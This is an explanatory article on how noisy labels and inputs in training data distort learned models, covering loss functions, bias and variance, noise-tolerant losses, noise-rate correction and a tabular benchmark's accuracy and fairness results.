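# Noise in training data: how it distorts learned models and which features of a learning algorithm limit the damage

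## What noise in training data is and how its damage is measured

Noise in training data is error in the examples a machine-learning model learns from, such as a wrong diagnosis in a patient's record, a photograph with the wrong caption, or a laboratory value that is slightly too high. A model fitted to such examples may copy the errors, average them away, or do something in between. The outcome depends partly on the errors and partly on the learning algorithm.

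Suppose a power company wants to predict a town's electricity demand from the outdoor temperature. The true relation between the two is the target function f, which gives the correct output f(x) for every input x. The company doesn't know f, but it has a training set of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a recorded output yᵢ, called its label. It fits a function approximator g to these examples. A function approximator is any model with adjustable numbers that can imitate a target function, such as a line, a decision tree or a neural network. A loss function turns the gap between a prediction and a label into a penalty, which for squared loss is (g(x) − y)². The learning algorithm adjusts the numbers in g until the total penalty over the training set is small.

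The loss compares predictions with labels and never with f. If the labels are wrong, a smaller loss need not mean a better model.

### The kinds of noise

Label noise is error in the recorded outputs. Where the output is a number, the usual description is additive:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

with errors εᵢ that average zero, have variance σ², and depend neither on xᵢ nor on one another. Measuring instruments are the everyday source. Kolmar and Grulke (2021), in *The effect of noise on the predictive limit of QSAR models*, a study of models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, defend the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution for such errors on the ground that they add up many small influences. An instrument out of calibration is a different matter. It pushes every reading the same way, the errors no longer average zero, and the model learns the offset along with everything else.

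In classification with K classes, a label error replaces the correct class with another. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) defines symmetric noise as errors that affect every label with the same probability η and are equally likely to produce any of the K − 1 wrong classes, so each wrong class has probability η/(K − 1). Typing mistakes are roughly symmetric. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025), a benchmark of 15 datasets with deliberately corrupted labels, gives the example of a clerk who mis-keys whether a customer will repay a loan.

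Class-conditional flips occur at a rate that depends on the true class. The entry in row i and column j of a transition matrix T gives the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. Benefit records could contain such noise. Jackson and colleagues suggest that food stamp recipients may be recorded as non-recipients more often than the reverse, because current recipients face stricter recertification.

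The rate of feature-dependent flips, which most papers call instance-dependent, varies with the input. For example, clinicians who expect diabetes in heavy patients will over-record it in those patients. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes the rate as P(ỹ | x, y), where x is the input, y is the true label and ỹ is the recorded one. For two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two flip rates at any input to sum to less than 1. If positives flip 70% of the time and negatives 30%, the recorded label is positive 30% of the time whichever class is true, so it carries no information. Rates of 60% for positives and 10% for negatives meet the requirement, but most recorded labels would still be wrong at an input whose true class is positive.

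Input noise corrupts the input but not the label, so the training set pairs xᵢ + δᵢ with the label of xᵢ. Blood pressure, for example, changes from hour to hour, so a single reading is an imprecise measure of a patient's usual level. Researchers have studied input noise less than label noise. Of the 72 methods for adding artificial noise that Sáez (2022) reviewed in *Noise Models in Classification*, 75% corrupt only labels, 22.2% only inputs, and 2.8% both.

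Noise can also be classed as random or systematic. Random errors are independent from one example to the next and, given the true label, do not depend on the input. Additive noise, symmetric flips and class-conditional flips are all random in this sense. Systematic errors depend on features of the example, so a model that has access to those features can learn the errors as if they were true. Systematic errors can do much more harm. In the tests by Jackson and colleagues, randomly flipping up to 40% of labels only modestly reduced the performance of Robust GBDT, a model built from many decision trees. Flipping 7% of all labels, concentrated in one subgroup, cut a neural network's AUC (the probability that it ranks a positive case above a negative one) by 4.4% on average. These two figures come from different models and are not directly comparable, but the benchmark's overall finding across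 22 models was also that systematic noise does more harm.

Sáez found the names "symmetric" and "uniform" used for two different procedures. One always picks a wrong class, while the other redraws the label from all the classes and sometimes picks the true one again. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (Barreto de Farias and de Castro, 2025) defines noise as redrawing each label with probability φ and describes the result as roughly 100φ% noise. With K classes, however, the share of wrong labels is only φ(K − 1)/K, so φ = 0.4 gives 20% with two classes and 36% with ten. The paper also explains a two-class result by saying that the labels swap as φ grows, but redrawing cannot produce a swap because it leaves half the labels correct even at φ = 1. It is safer to quote the noise rate, the share of training labels that are wrong.

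### An example with a known target

The target function behind a real dataset is seldom known. To see exactly what noise does, researchers can choose a target function themselves and add noise to the data it generates.

In a simple example, 100 inputs are evenly spaced around a circle of length 1, at 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. Positions 0 and 1 are the same point, so the data have no ends. The target is f(x) = sin(2πx), a single wave between −1 and 1. Each label is the height of the wave plus an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. The noise variance is therefore 0.09, while the squared height of the wave averages 0.5. A Gaussian is the natural choice for the errors, though most calculations with squared loss require only the variance.

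In the classification version, the true class is the sign of the sine, which is +1 on the first half of the circle and −1 on the second. Each label flips with the same probability η at every input. The inputs start at 0.005 so that fifty fall in each class and none fall where the sine is zero. With η = 0.2, about twenty of the 100 labels are wrong.

### Clean error and what noisy labels do to it

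Clean error is the error of a model g measured against the target function f. Under squared loss, it is the average of (g(x) − f(x))². In classification, it is the share of inputs for which the model's class differs from the true class. We can compute clean error in the sine example, where f is known. In practice, people score a model on a test set of examples held back from training, whose labels usually come from the same instrument or annotators as the training labels.

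Write a fresh test label as y = f(x) + ε. Then g − y equals (g − f) − ε, and squaring and averaging gives

mean (g − y)² = mean (g − f)² − 2 · mean ε(g − f) + mean ε²

The model never saw this ε during training, so ε is independent of g − f and the middle term averages zero. Hence

noisy error = clean error + σ²

Every model's score rises by the same amount. In the sine example, a perfect model scores 0.09, a model with a clean error of 0.01 scores 0.10, and one with a clean error of 0.02 scores 0.11. A twofold difference in clean error therefore becomes a ten percent difference in score. The better model still scores lower on average, but in a small test set, random variation can easily be larger than that difference.

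Kolmar and Grulke measured the effect of noise on models trained on eight chemical and toxicological datasets. They treated the recorded values as true, added Gaussian noise in steps up to 14% of each dataset's range, trained four standard algorithms on the noisy data, and scored each model against both the noisy and the original test values. For each unit increase in the standard deviation of the added noise, the root-mean-square error against the noisy values grew by 0.36 to 0.98 units. Against the original values, it grew by at most 0.27 units, and by no more than 0.13 in 29 of the 32 combinations of dataset and algorithm. Kolmar and Grulke acknowledge that the original values also contained measurement errors, but the results are still evidence against a common belief in their field that a model cannot be more accurate than the data it learned from.

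They go too far in concluding that two algorithms with the same observed error on one dataset could differ by a factor of 1.8 in true error. If the noise is random, the identity above implies that algorithms with equal errors on the same noisy test labels also have equal clean errors, apart from sampling variation. The factor of 1.8 comes from comparing how fast the errors grow with noise, rather than the errors themselves.

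If σ² is known, one can subtract it. Repeated measurements give an estimate of σ², because two independent readings of the same quantity differ by ε − ε′, whose mean square is 2σ². But repeats are often missing. Kolmar and Grulke cite a collection of 358,523 drug-metabolism measurements in which 87% had a single replicate. The estimate also misses any error common to both readings, because that error cancels in the difference.

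The noise variance also limits how well any model should score in a fair test. Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024), in *Are we fitting data or noise?*, estimated this limit for nine datasets by adding noise the size of the experimental error to the labels and scoring the original labels against the noisy copy. Published models had reached or passed the limit on three datasets, and on a fourth a model had passed a looser limit that allows for some prediction error. For a dataset on how easily compounds cross a layer of intestinal cells, the lowest achievable mean absolute error was estimated at 0.34 log units, but one published model had an error of 0.27. Since no model can predict random noise in fresh labels, the likely explanations are that the estimate of experimental error is too high or that the training and test labels share some of their errors. More data would make the estimate of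 the limit more precise but would not change the limit itself.

Flipped labels distort error rates in a similar way. With two classes and symmetric flips, a model with clean error e disagrees with the test label either when the model is wrong and the label right, or when the model is right and the label wrong. The two probabilities add up to

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

At η = 0.2, clean errors of 0%, 5% and 10% become 20%, 23% and 26%. Their order again stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink to 60% of their original size.

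Systematic noise gives no such assurance. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers judged each flagged label that the researchers sent for checking. Correcting the errors left the ranking of models unchanged. But on the mislabelled examples alone, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often, so they had evidently learned the labelling mistakes. If the share of mislabelled examples in ImageNet rose by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50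 on corrected labels, while a comparison on the original labels could still favour ResNet-50. Northcutt and colleagues also use "systematic" for confusions between similar classes, such as tiger and cheetah, although these count as random if every tiger is equally likely to be mislabelled. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports a similar problem in an audit of 51 datasets, where flaws such as conflicting labels could change which algorithm appeared to work best.

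### Bias, variance and interpolation

A single clean error does not show where the damage came from. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source, each with its own noise, and fitting the same kind of model to each. Call one of the fits g and the average of all of them ḡ. At any input,

g − f = (g − ḡ) + (ḡ − f)

Square both sides and average over the training sets. The cross term 2(g − ḡ)(ḡ − f) drops out, because ḡ − f is the same for every training set and g − ḡ averages zero. So

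mean (g − f)² = (ḡ − f)² + mean (g − ḡ)²

The first term on the right is the bias (many textbooks call it the squared bias), the part of the clean error that remains after averaging over many noisy training sets. The second is the variance, the part that comes from the particular noisy set drawn. The sum is exact for squared loss, but classification error rates do not split as simply into these two terms.

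For methods such as ordinary least squares, whose predictions are weighted sums of the labels, additive random noise in the labels adds only to the variance of the predictions. Systematic noise causes bias because it recurs in every training set, so averaging predictions across training sets does not remove it. Noise in the inputs also causes bias because it flattens the fitted curve, an effect known as attenuation. Fitting a straight line to a wave-shaped relationship causes bias even without noise.

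A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, so that g(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. It therefore reproduces all of the noise at the training inputs. How far the damage spreads to the points between them varies greatly between models, and some interpolation is nearly harmless.

For the sine example, the table compares the true curve, a model that interpolates, and a model that predicts the mean of the labels at every input. All values are exact expectations at the 100 training inputs.

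| Model | Bias | Variance | Clean error | Error on its own training labels | Error on fresh noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sine curve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Interpolating model | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.0009 | 0.5009 | 0.5891 | 0.5909 |

When error is measured on the training labels, the interpolating model scores better than the true function. The step that removed the middle term in the earlier derivation fails here because the model was fitted to these labels, so its predictions depend on their particular errors. Measuring error on fresh labels ranks the models correctly, though it includes the extra 0.09. The constant model has the opposite problem, since it hardly responds to the noise but is by far the worst of the three.

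Someone with a noisy dataset therefore has to answer four questions. The first is whether the errors are in the labels or the inputs, which usually means finding out how each column was recorded. The second is whether the errors are random or systematic. One way to check is to relabel a sample carefully and see whether the mistakes cluster in certain kinds of example. The third is how much of the noise reaches the fitted function. This depends on more than the noise rate, since the interpolating model and the constant absorb different amounts of noise from identical data. The fourth is what one can change: the loss function, when training stops, the averaging of models or labels, the weight of each example, or the measurements themselves.

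## Predicting what wrong labels teach the model, and choosing a loss function

More data removes only some of the damage that wrong labels do. Given unlimited examples at every input, a model that can represent any function would output, for each input, the value with the smallest average loss over the labels recorded there. If that value is correct, the noise only slows learning, but if it is wrong, more data of the same kind will not help.

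### Numerical labels

Let m be the mean of the labels at one input and c the model's prediction there. Under squared loss,

mean (y − c)² = mean (y − m)² + (m − c)²

The prediction c appears only in the last term, which is zero when c = m. Minimizing squared loss therefore gives the conditional mean, the average label at that input. If the errors average zero, the conditional mean equals f(x), so a model can still learn f(x) from noisy labels given enough data.

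Absolute loss is |y − c| for a label y and a prediction c. Raising c by a small step adds that step to the loss for every label below c and subtracts it for every label above. The total stops falling when half the labels lie on each side, so minimizing absolute loss gives the conditional median.

In the sine example, the Gaussian errors have mean and median zero, so squared loss and absolute loss both recover the true wave. If a faulty logger adds 10 to a random 5% of the labels, the mean label rises by 0.5 at every input, and squared loss yields a wave 0.5 too high, however many examples there are. The median rises by only 0.02, so absolute loss yields a wave 0.02 too high.

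Squared loss does better when the errors are skewed but average zero. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.3, shifted down by 0.3, so that most are slightly negative and a few are large and positive. The standard deviation is still 0.3 and the mean is still zero, so squared loss recovers the wave exactly. But the median error is −0.09, so absolute loss puts the wave 0.09 too low. Absolute loss is safer when the large errors are blunders, but an insurer predicting the average claim should use squared loss because the few very large claims are real.

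Even when outliers cancel on average, squared loss needs more labels to reach the same precision. If the logger added 10 and subtracted 10 equally often, the noise variance would rise from 0.09 to 5.09. With purely Gaussian errors, however, a median needs about 57% more labels than a mean for the same precision. A common compromise is the Huber loss, which is squared for small gaps and absolute for large ones.

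### Flipped labels

With two classes coded 0 and 1, the mean label at an input is the share of labels that are 1, so squared loss recovers the probability of a recorded 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, recovers the same probability. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call a loss proper if its average is smallest when the predicted probability equals the actual one. When labels are noisy, a proper loss recovers the probability of the recorded label rather than the true label.

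Let p be the true probability of class 1 at some input. Suppose a true 0 becomes a recorded 1 at rate a, and a true 1 becomes a recorded 0 at rate b. A recorded 1 is either a true 1 that survived, with probability (1 − b)p, or a true 0 that flipped, with probability a(1 − p). The sum is

probability of a recorded 1 = a + (1 − a − b)p

For symmetric flips at rate η, the probability that the recorded label is 1 becomes η + (1 − 2η)p, where p is the true probability. When η is below one half, this value lies on the same side of one half as p and equals one half only when p does. The decision boundary therefore stays where it was, but the model's confidence shrinks. In the sine example with η = 0.2, the true probabilities of 0 and 1 become 0.2 and 0.8.

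The lower confidence matters to anyone who acts at a threshold other than one half. Reid and Williamson work out which inputs end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose 20% of the training labels were flipped at random. A clinic that treats patients whose predicted risk exceeds 30% will then treat everyone with a true risk above 17%. A clinic with a 10% threshold will treat everybody, because no predicted risk falls below 20%.

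Unequal flip rates move the boundary itself. The recorded label is more often 1 than 0 only where

p > (½ − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0 and b = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. At an input where 75% of cases are truly positive, only 45% of labels are positive, so the model predicts 0. The noise changes predictions only at inputs where the classes overlap. In the sine example, every true probability is 0 or 1, so the same noise gives positive-label shares of 0 and 0.6, and the boundary doesn't move.

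When a + b is below 1, the recorded probability still rises with p, so both rank the inputs in the same order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out that a scoring function learned from such labels can therefore be optimal, and the only difficulty is choosing the threshold. In the example with b = 0.4, the right threshold on the model's output is 0.3, the recorded probability at p = ½. This argument applies to an ideal score. With limited data, the noise makes the ranking less accurate too.

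Symmetric flips among K classes have much the same effect as flips between two classes. The recorded probability of class k is η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))pₖ, which keeps the classes in the same order of probability as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, the true class can remain the most common label even when nearly 90% of labels are wrong.

All this assumes that the flip rates are the same at every input. If they vary, the recorded probability is a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x))p(x), and the model can learn only this total. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes the problem as one where the distribution of inputs stays the same but the label probabilities at each input change. In the example of clinicians who over-record diabetes in heavy patients, suppose 20% of a group of heavy patients have the disease, and clinicians also record it in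 40% of those who don't. The recorded share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The model will classify these patients as diabetic and rank them above lean patients whose true risk is 45%.

Correct labels from a population in which 52% really had diabetes would look exactly the same. No loss function computed from the inputs and recorded labels can distinguish the two situations, so a model learns feature-dependent errors as if they were correct labels. Telling the situations apart requires outside information, such as a carefully relabelled sample or a trustworthy assumption about where the errors occur.

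### Noise-tolerant losses

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Softmax*, call a loss noise-tolerant if the model that minimises its average on noisy labels also minimises its average on clean labels. A sufficient condition is symmetry. Let L(q, k) be the loss when the model predicts the class probabilities q = (q₁, …, q_K) and the label is k. The loss is symmetric if

L(q, 1) + L(q, 2) + … + L(q, K) = C

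for every prediction q, with the same constant C. Under symmetric noise, an example whose true class is y has the average loss

(1 − η)L(q, y) + η/(K − 1) · (C − L(q, y)) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) L(q, y) + ηC/(K − 1)

The noise multiplies the clean loss by a constant and adds another constant. As long as the multiplier is positive, the same model minimizes both the clean and the noisy loss.

Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the condition. For a classifier, it is the sum of the absolute gaps between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. This equals 2(1 − q_y), where q_y is the predicted probability of the recorded class, and summing it over all K labels gives 2(K − 1) whatever the prediction. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition because its sum depends on the prediction. With ten classes, the sum is 23.0 if the model gives every class 0.1,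 and 41.5 if it gives one class 0.91 and the rest 0.01. Under cross-entropy, random wrong labels therefore penalize confident predictions, and the penalty has no upper limit.

A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient with respect to the recorded class's score is −(1 − q_y) for cross-entropy and −2q_y(1 − q_y) for MAE, where q_y is the probability the model gives that class. If the model has learned enough to give a wrong label a probability of 0.01, the gradient's magnitude is 0.99 for cross-entropy and about 0.02 for MAE, so training raises the wrong label's score much less with MAE.

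The same factor also weakens the effect of correct labels that the model has not yet learned. An untrained network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so training with MAE barely changes it. When Wang and colleagues trained networks with clean labels on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, cross-entropy reached 70.8% accuracy, while MAE, despite its noise tolerance, reached only 5.3%.

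Much of the later work tries to keep the noise tolerance without the slow fitting. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* traces this work from symmetric losses, through mixtures of MAE and cross-entropy, to asymmetric losses. The best-known mixture is generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu introduced in 2018. Its formula is (1 − q_yʳ)/r, where r is between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as r approaches 0 and is half of MAE at r = 1. At r = 0.7 and q_y = 0.01, its slope with respect to q_y is about −4, compared with −100 for cross-entropy and −2 for MAE.

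On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, Wang and colleagues found that generalized cross-entropy raised accuracy under 40% symmetric noise from 58.5% to 82.2%, but lowered it by one point on clean labels. With 40% class-dependent noise, its accuracy was 74.0%, slightly below cross-entropy's 75.3%.

Asymmetric losses relax the symmetry condition. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) defines them using a weight wₖ for each label k, with one label weighted more than any other. A loss is asymmetric if minimising the weighted sum of losses gives the same prediction as minimising the loss for the heaviest label alone. Such a loss tolerates noise wherever the true label is more common than any single wrong one.

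For a loss that depends only on q_y, moving a little probability from a wrong class to the right one changes the average loss by the slopes at the two classes, each multiplied by the frequency of its label. The move always lowers the average loss if the ratio of the loss's steepest slope to its shallowest is no larger than the ratio of the right label's frequency to the wrong label's. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) works this out for ten classes and 80% symmetric noise. The right label has frequency 0.2 and each wrong label 0.8/9, so the ratio of slopes can be as large as 2.25. The ratio is 1 for MAE and infinite for cross-entropy. A curved loss with a ratio between 1 and 2.25 can therefore meet the condition and be easier to fit than MAE.

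Wang and colleagues change the predictions rather than the loss. Their ε-softmax adds a number m to the largest predicted probability and divides all the probabilities by m + 1. When m is large, one class gets nearly all the probability, so the sum of almost any loss over the labels hardly depends on which class that is. This makes the loss close to symmetric. They combine cross-entropy on the adjusted probabilities with mean absolute error (MAE). The better choice of m depends on the kind of noise, so someone who doesn't know the kind may easily choose badly. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, accuracy rose from 39.4% at m = 100 to 59.2% at m = 10,000. With 40% class-dependent noise, it fell from 48.5% at m = 100 to 40.4% at m = 10,000 and 7.6% at m = 100,000.

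Hu and Ma built two further losses from simple one-variable functions. One part of each loss raises the probability of the recorded class and lowers those of the other classes, and a second part compares the recorded class with every other class in pairs. The table gives some of their CIFAR-100 results as the percentage of test images classified correctly. The human labels come from annotators who made real mistakes.

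| Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% class-dependent | 60% feature-dependent | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4 | 40.0 | 7.8 | 41.8 | 24.7 | 49.7 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 64.6 | 57.5 | 20.8 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 51.6 |
| Normalized cross-entropy (symmetric) | 29.5 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 20.5 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| Joint asymmetric loss (2025) | 70.7 | 64.4 | 22.9 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 59.3 |
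| Hu and Ma's BQF (2026) | 71.5 | 64.6 | 29.8 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 59.8 |

The losses from 2025 and 2026 no longer reduce accuracy on clean labels, and they help against every kind of noise in the table. Their success with feature-dependent noise is consistent with the diabetes example, where the wrong label was in the majority. With many classes, wrong labels can be spread over several classes, so that the correct label is still the most common one at most inputs even when 60% of labels are wrong.

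The gains are smaller on data with naturally occurring errors. On Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with noisy labels, Hu and Ma's better loss scored 70.0%, compared with 68.0% for cross-entropy. Those networks were pretrained on another image collection, and Wang and colleagues attribute the small differences between losses on this dataset to such pretraining.

Cross-entropy's fall in accuracy from 71% to 40% under symmetric noise comes from limited data. With unlimited data, its probabilities would be wrong but its most probable class would still be the right one. It would then meet Hu and Ma's definition of noise tolerance, which requires only that the predicted classes be equally accurate, but not Wang and colleagues' definition. With limited data, the network fits individual wrong labels instead of averaging over many labels at similar inputs. A loss with a weaker pull toward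 those labels delays this but may not prevent it. Hu and Ma show that accuracy under generalized cross-entropy, and under a loss with an asymmetric component, levels off or falls late in training, so when to stop training matters even with a robust loss.

A second limit is that noise-tolerant losses don't repair a shifted boundary where classes overlap. Hu and Ma exclude this case by assuming that every input has exactly one correct class, and Wang and colleagues' guarantee excludes it by requiring a model with zero loss on clean data. With two classes, MAE selects the more common recorded label. For a = 0 and b = 0.4, it predicts class 1 only where p exceeds 0.83, just as cross-entropy does, but it doesn't provide the probabilities needed to correct the threshold. MAE is therefore a poor choice for a medical risk model with unequal flip rates, even though it meets the definition of noise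 tolerance.

Reid and Williamson prove a related result, that convex proper losses do not recover true probabilities from randomly flipped labels. They note that this result concerns probabilities rather than classes, although convex losses can also ruin the predicted classes in boosting, which combines many weak models into one.

### Correcting for known noise rates

If a and b are known, one can train as usual and undo the noise afterwards:

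p = (probability of a recorded 1 − a) / (1 − a − b)

One can also build the correction into the loss. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives the matrix for doing so. Let L₁ and L₀ be the losses for labels 1 and 0. The corrected losses are

- for a recorded 1: ((1 − a)L₁ − bL₀) / (1 − a − b)
- for a recorded 0: ((1 − b)L₀ − aL₁) / (1 − a − b)

When the true label is 1, the recorded label is 1 with probability 1 − b and 0 with probability b. Averaging the two corrected losses with these weights gives exactly L₁. The same calculation works for a true 0, so the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average.

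This method, called backward correction, has two weaknesses. First, dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies random variation, fivefold when both rates are 0.4. At those rates and p = ½, estimating the true probability takes 25 times as many labels as it would without noise. Second, the negative terms can make the loss fall without limit and training collapse, which is why *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) leaves backward correction out of its main analysis.

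Forward correction applies the noise to the model's prediction before comparing it with the label, and it has no negative terms. If the model predicts class 1 with probability q, the loss uses a + (1 − a − b)q as the probability that the recorded label is 1. With more classes, the transition matrix T applies the noise. Given unlimited data, the loss is lowest at q = p, so the model learns the true probabilities from noisy labels.

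Many researchers blamed forward correction's disappointing results on poor estimates of the transition matrix T. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving networks the exact matrix. Accuracy first rose above that of uncorrected training, then fell back to the same level. In their comparison on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, forward correction scored 63.3% and plain cross-entropy 62.9%.

With symmetric noise at rate 0.2 and a recorded label of 1, the forward-corrected loss is −log(0.2 + 0.6q), where q is the predicted probability that the true label is 1. This loss is smallest at q = 1, so a network that can fit every image separately learns to predict the recorded label with or without the correction. Forward correction changes the result only when several examples share a prediction, so that the model has to average over their labels.

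Feng and colleagues attribute the early advantage, which was larger on CIFAR-100, to ambiguous images for which the noise changes the most common label. Symmetric noise produces no such images because it keeps the classes in the same order of probability. In that case, the advantage more likely comes from the smaller gradient that forward correction gives to a recorded label, which slows the fitting of wrong labels.

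They then added two aids to forward correction: pretraining without labels, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, a simple classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network reached 85.6% accuracy. Mixup alone reached 71.6%, so the pretrained features probably account for much of the gain. On Clothing1M, the frozen network reached only 61.9%, against 69.0% for cross-entropy. Training the whole pretrained network raised accuracy to 72.2%.

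Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, found a similar but smaller benefit from limiting the fit. With the matrix T known and 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, forward correction scored 68.4% after full training, 72.0% with early stopping, and 73.7% with early stopping and Mixup. Their method scored 75.4%. It combines the model's prediction with T to calculate which true class most probably produced each recorded label. If that class differs from the label, training pushes the model further towards it, and the push is stronger the further the class leads the next most probable one.

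In practice, the noise rates a and b have to be estimated. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) builds a classifier from estimates of the highest and lowest recorded probability. The recorded probability is a at an input that certainly belongs to class 0, and 1 − b at one that certainly belongs to class 1. The approach needs inputs of both kinds. Suppose a = 0 and b = 0.4, but the input most likely to belong to class 1 has a true probability of only 0.9. The highest recorded probability is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so b is estimated as 0.46 instead of 0.4.

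Relabelling is an alternative. If experts find 100 true positives and 40 of them carry a negative label, the estimate of b is 0.4, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.5. To see what an error of this size does, write a′ and b′ for the assumed rates. The corrected probability is

q = (a − a′ + (1 − a − b)p) / (1 − a′ − b′)

With true rates of 0 and 0.4, assuming b′ = 0.3 makes the model predict class 1 where p exceeds 0.58. Assuming b′ = 0.5 lowers that threshold to 0.42. Both are much closer to the correct threshold of 0.5 than the uncorrected 0.83, so even a rough estimate is worth using here.

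Correction can also do harm when it isn't needed. If both rates are 0.4, the uncorrected boundary is already at one half. Underestimating a as 0.35, with b correct, moves it to 0.375. The small divisor is again the cause, since an error of 0.05 in one rate is large compared with the remaining signal of 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues give a bound for problems with many classes. If the two matrix entries in a comparison are each wrong by at most 20%, the odds between the two candidate classes shift by at most a factor of 1.5, so a class that leads by more than that stays ahead. In their perturbation tests, errors in the off-diagonal entries (the chances of particular mistakes) changed the selected class more than equally large errors on the diagonal. This makes sense because off-diagonal entries are usually smaller, so the same absolute error is a larger fraction of them.

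Using an estimate of T instead of the true matrix lowered performance moderately in the experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, forward correction scored 66.7% with the estimated matrix and 68.4% with the true one. With 40% class-dependent noise, the scores were 85.5% and 87.5%.

A robust loss may work better for human mistakes, which need not follow any fixed matrix. On the noisiest human-labelled version of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report best scores during training of 77.7% for cross-entropy, 79.8% for forward correction, 80.7% for generalized cross-entropy and 83.7% for their own loss.

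### Random and biased errors in the Fault Lines benchmark

Most of these experiments used images, but the Fault Lines benchmark of Jackson and colleagues uses tables, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. Its 15 datasets cover subjects such as loans, hospital stays and public benefits, and range from about 2,200 rows to 4 million. It tests 22 classifiers, including linear models, boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for fairness.

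In the random-noise experiments, the researchers flipped between 5% and 50% of training labels. The table compares five classifiers by their average results across the datasets. Robust GBDT and CatBoost are boosted trees, FT Transformer and ResNet are neural networks, and SVM is a linear model. Two datasets had too many columns for FT Transformer.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean labels (%) | Accuracy, 30–40% flipped (%) | AUC, clean labels (%) | AUC, 30–40% flipped (%) |
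|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust GBDT | 85.4 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| CatBoost | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 78.8 |
| FT Transformer | 85.1 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| ResNet | 83.8 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 76.9 |
| SVM | 83.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 71.8 |

Robust GBDT lost only about one point of accuracy, which fits the calculation that symmetric flips don't move the decision boundary. Its AUC fell by four points, as much as ResNet's. Symmetric flips would not change an ideal ranking, so the drop reflects limited data. Accuracy can also be high for a poor model on datasets where one outcome is rare, because always predicting the common outcome is usually correct.

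Jackson and colleagues report no statistically significant decline in performance for the leading models up to 40% noise. A test on only 15 very different datasets could easily miss a real decline. The decline was significant at 50% noise, which was inevitable because such labels carry no information.

The drop in accuracy varied with the data and the tuning. CatBoost, SVM and FT Transformer lost more accuracy on datasets with many columns. For FT Transformer, 30% noise lowered accuracy by 0.8% with the best settings, but by 2.2% on average over all the settings tried. Someone who has only noisy labels to choose settings with may not find the best ones.

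The biased-noise experiments flipped labels at a rate of 30% within one subgroup, mostly in one direction, and left all other labels unchanged. In the hypertension dataset, only poor people with a positive label were affected. This changed between 5.7% and 10% of the labels in each dataset, about 7% on average. It lowered ResNet's AUC by the 4.4% average mentioned earlier, about as much as flipping 30–40% of labels at random. On the hypertension data, CatBoost's accuracy also dropped much more under biased noise than under random noise at the same overall rate.

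The flip-rate formula suggests why such noise is also unfair. Suppose that 30% of poor people with hypertension are recorded as healthy and that all other labels are right. Within this group a = 0 and b = 0.3, so an ideal model predicts hypertension only where the true probability exceeds 0.71. The boundary for everyone else remains at 0.5, so poor patients would need much stronger signs of disease to get the same prediction.

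Jackson and colleagues measured how biased noise changed several such gaps between groups. The gap in equality of opportunity, which compares the share of actual positives the model detects in each group, widened by 0.216 on average. The gap in equalized odds, which also takes false alarms into account, widened by up to 0.348. The gap in demographic parity, which compares how often the model predicts a positive outcome, widened by up to 0.143. For predictive parity, which compares how often positive predictions are correct, the effect ranged from almost nothing to 0.102.

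Overall scores can hide these changes. In the unemployment dataset, accuracy stayed near 97% while logistic regression's gap in equality of opportunity grew from about 0.16 to as much as 0.79. Only about 3.5% of people in that dataset belong to the positive class, so even a high error rate among them barely affects accuracy. On the income and public health coverage data, fairness also worsened considerably while ResNet's AUC changed little, but the hospital mortality data showed the reverse.

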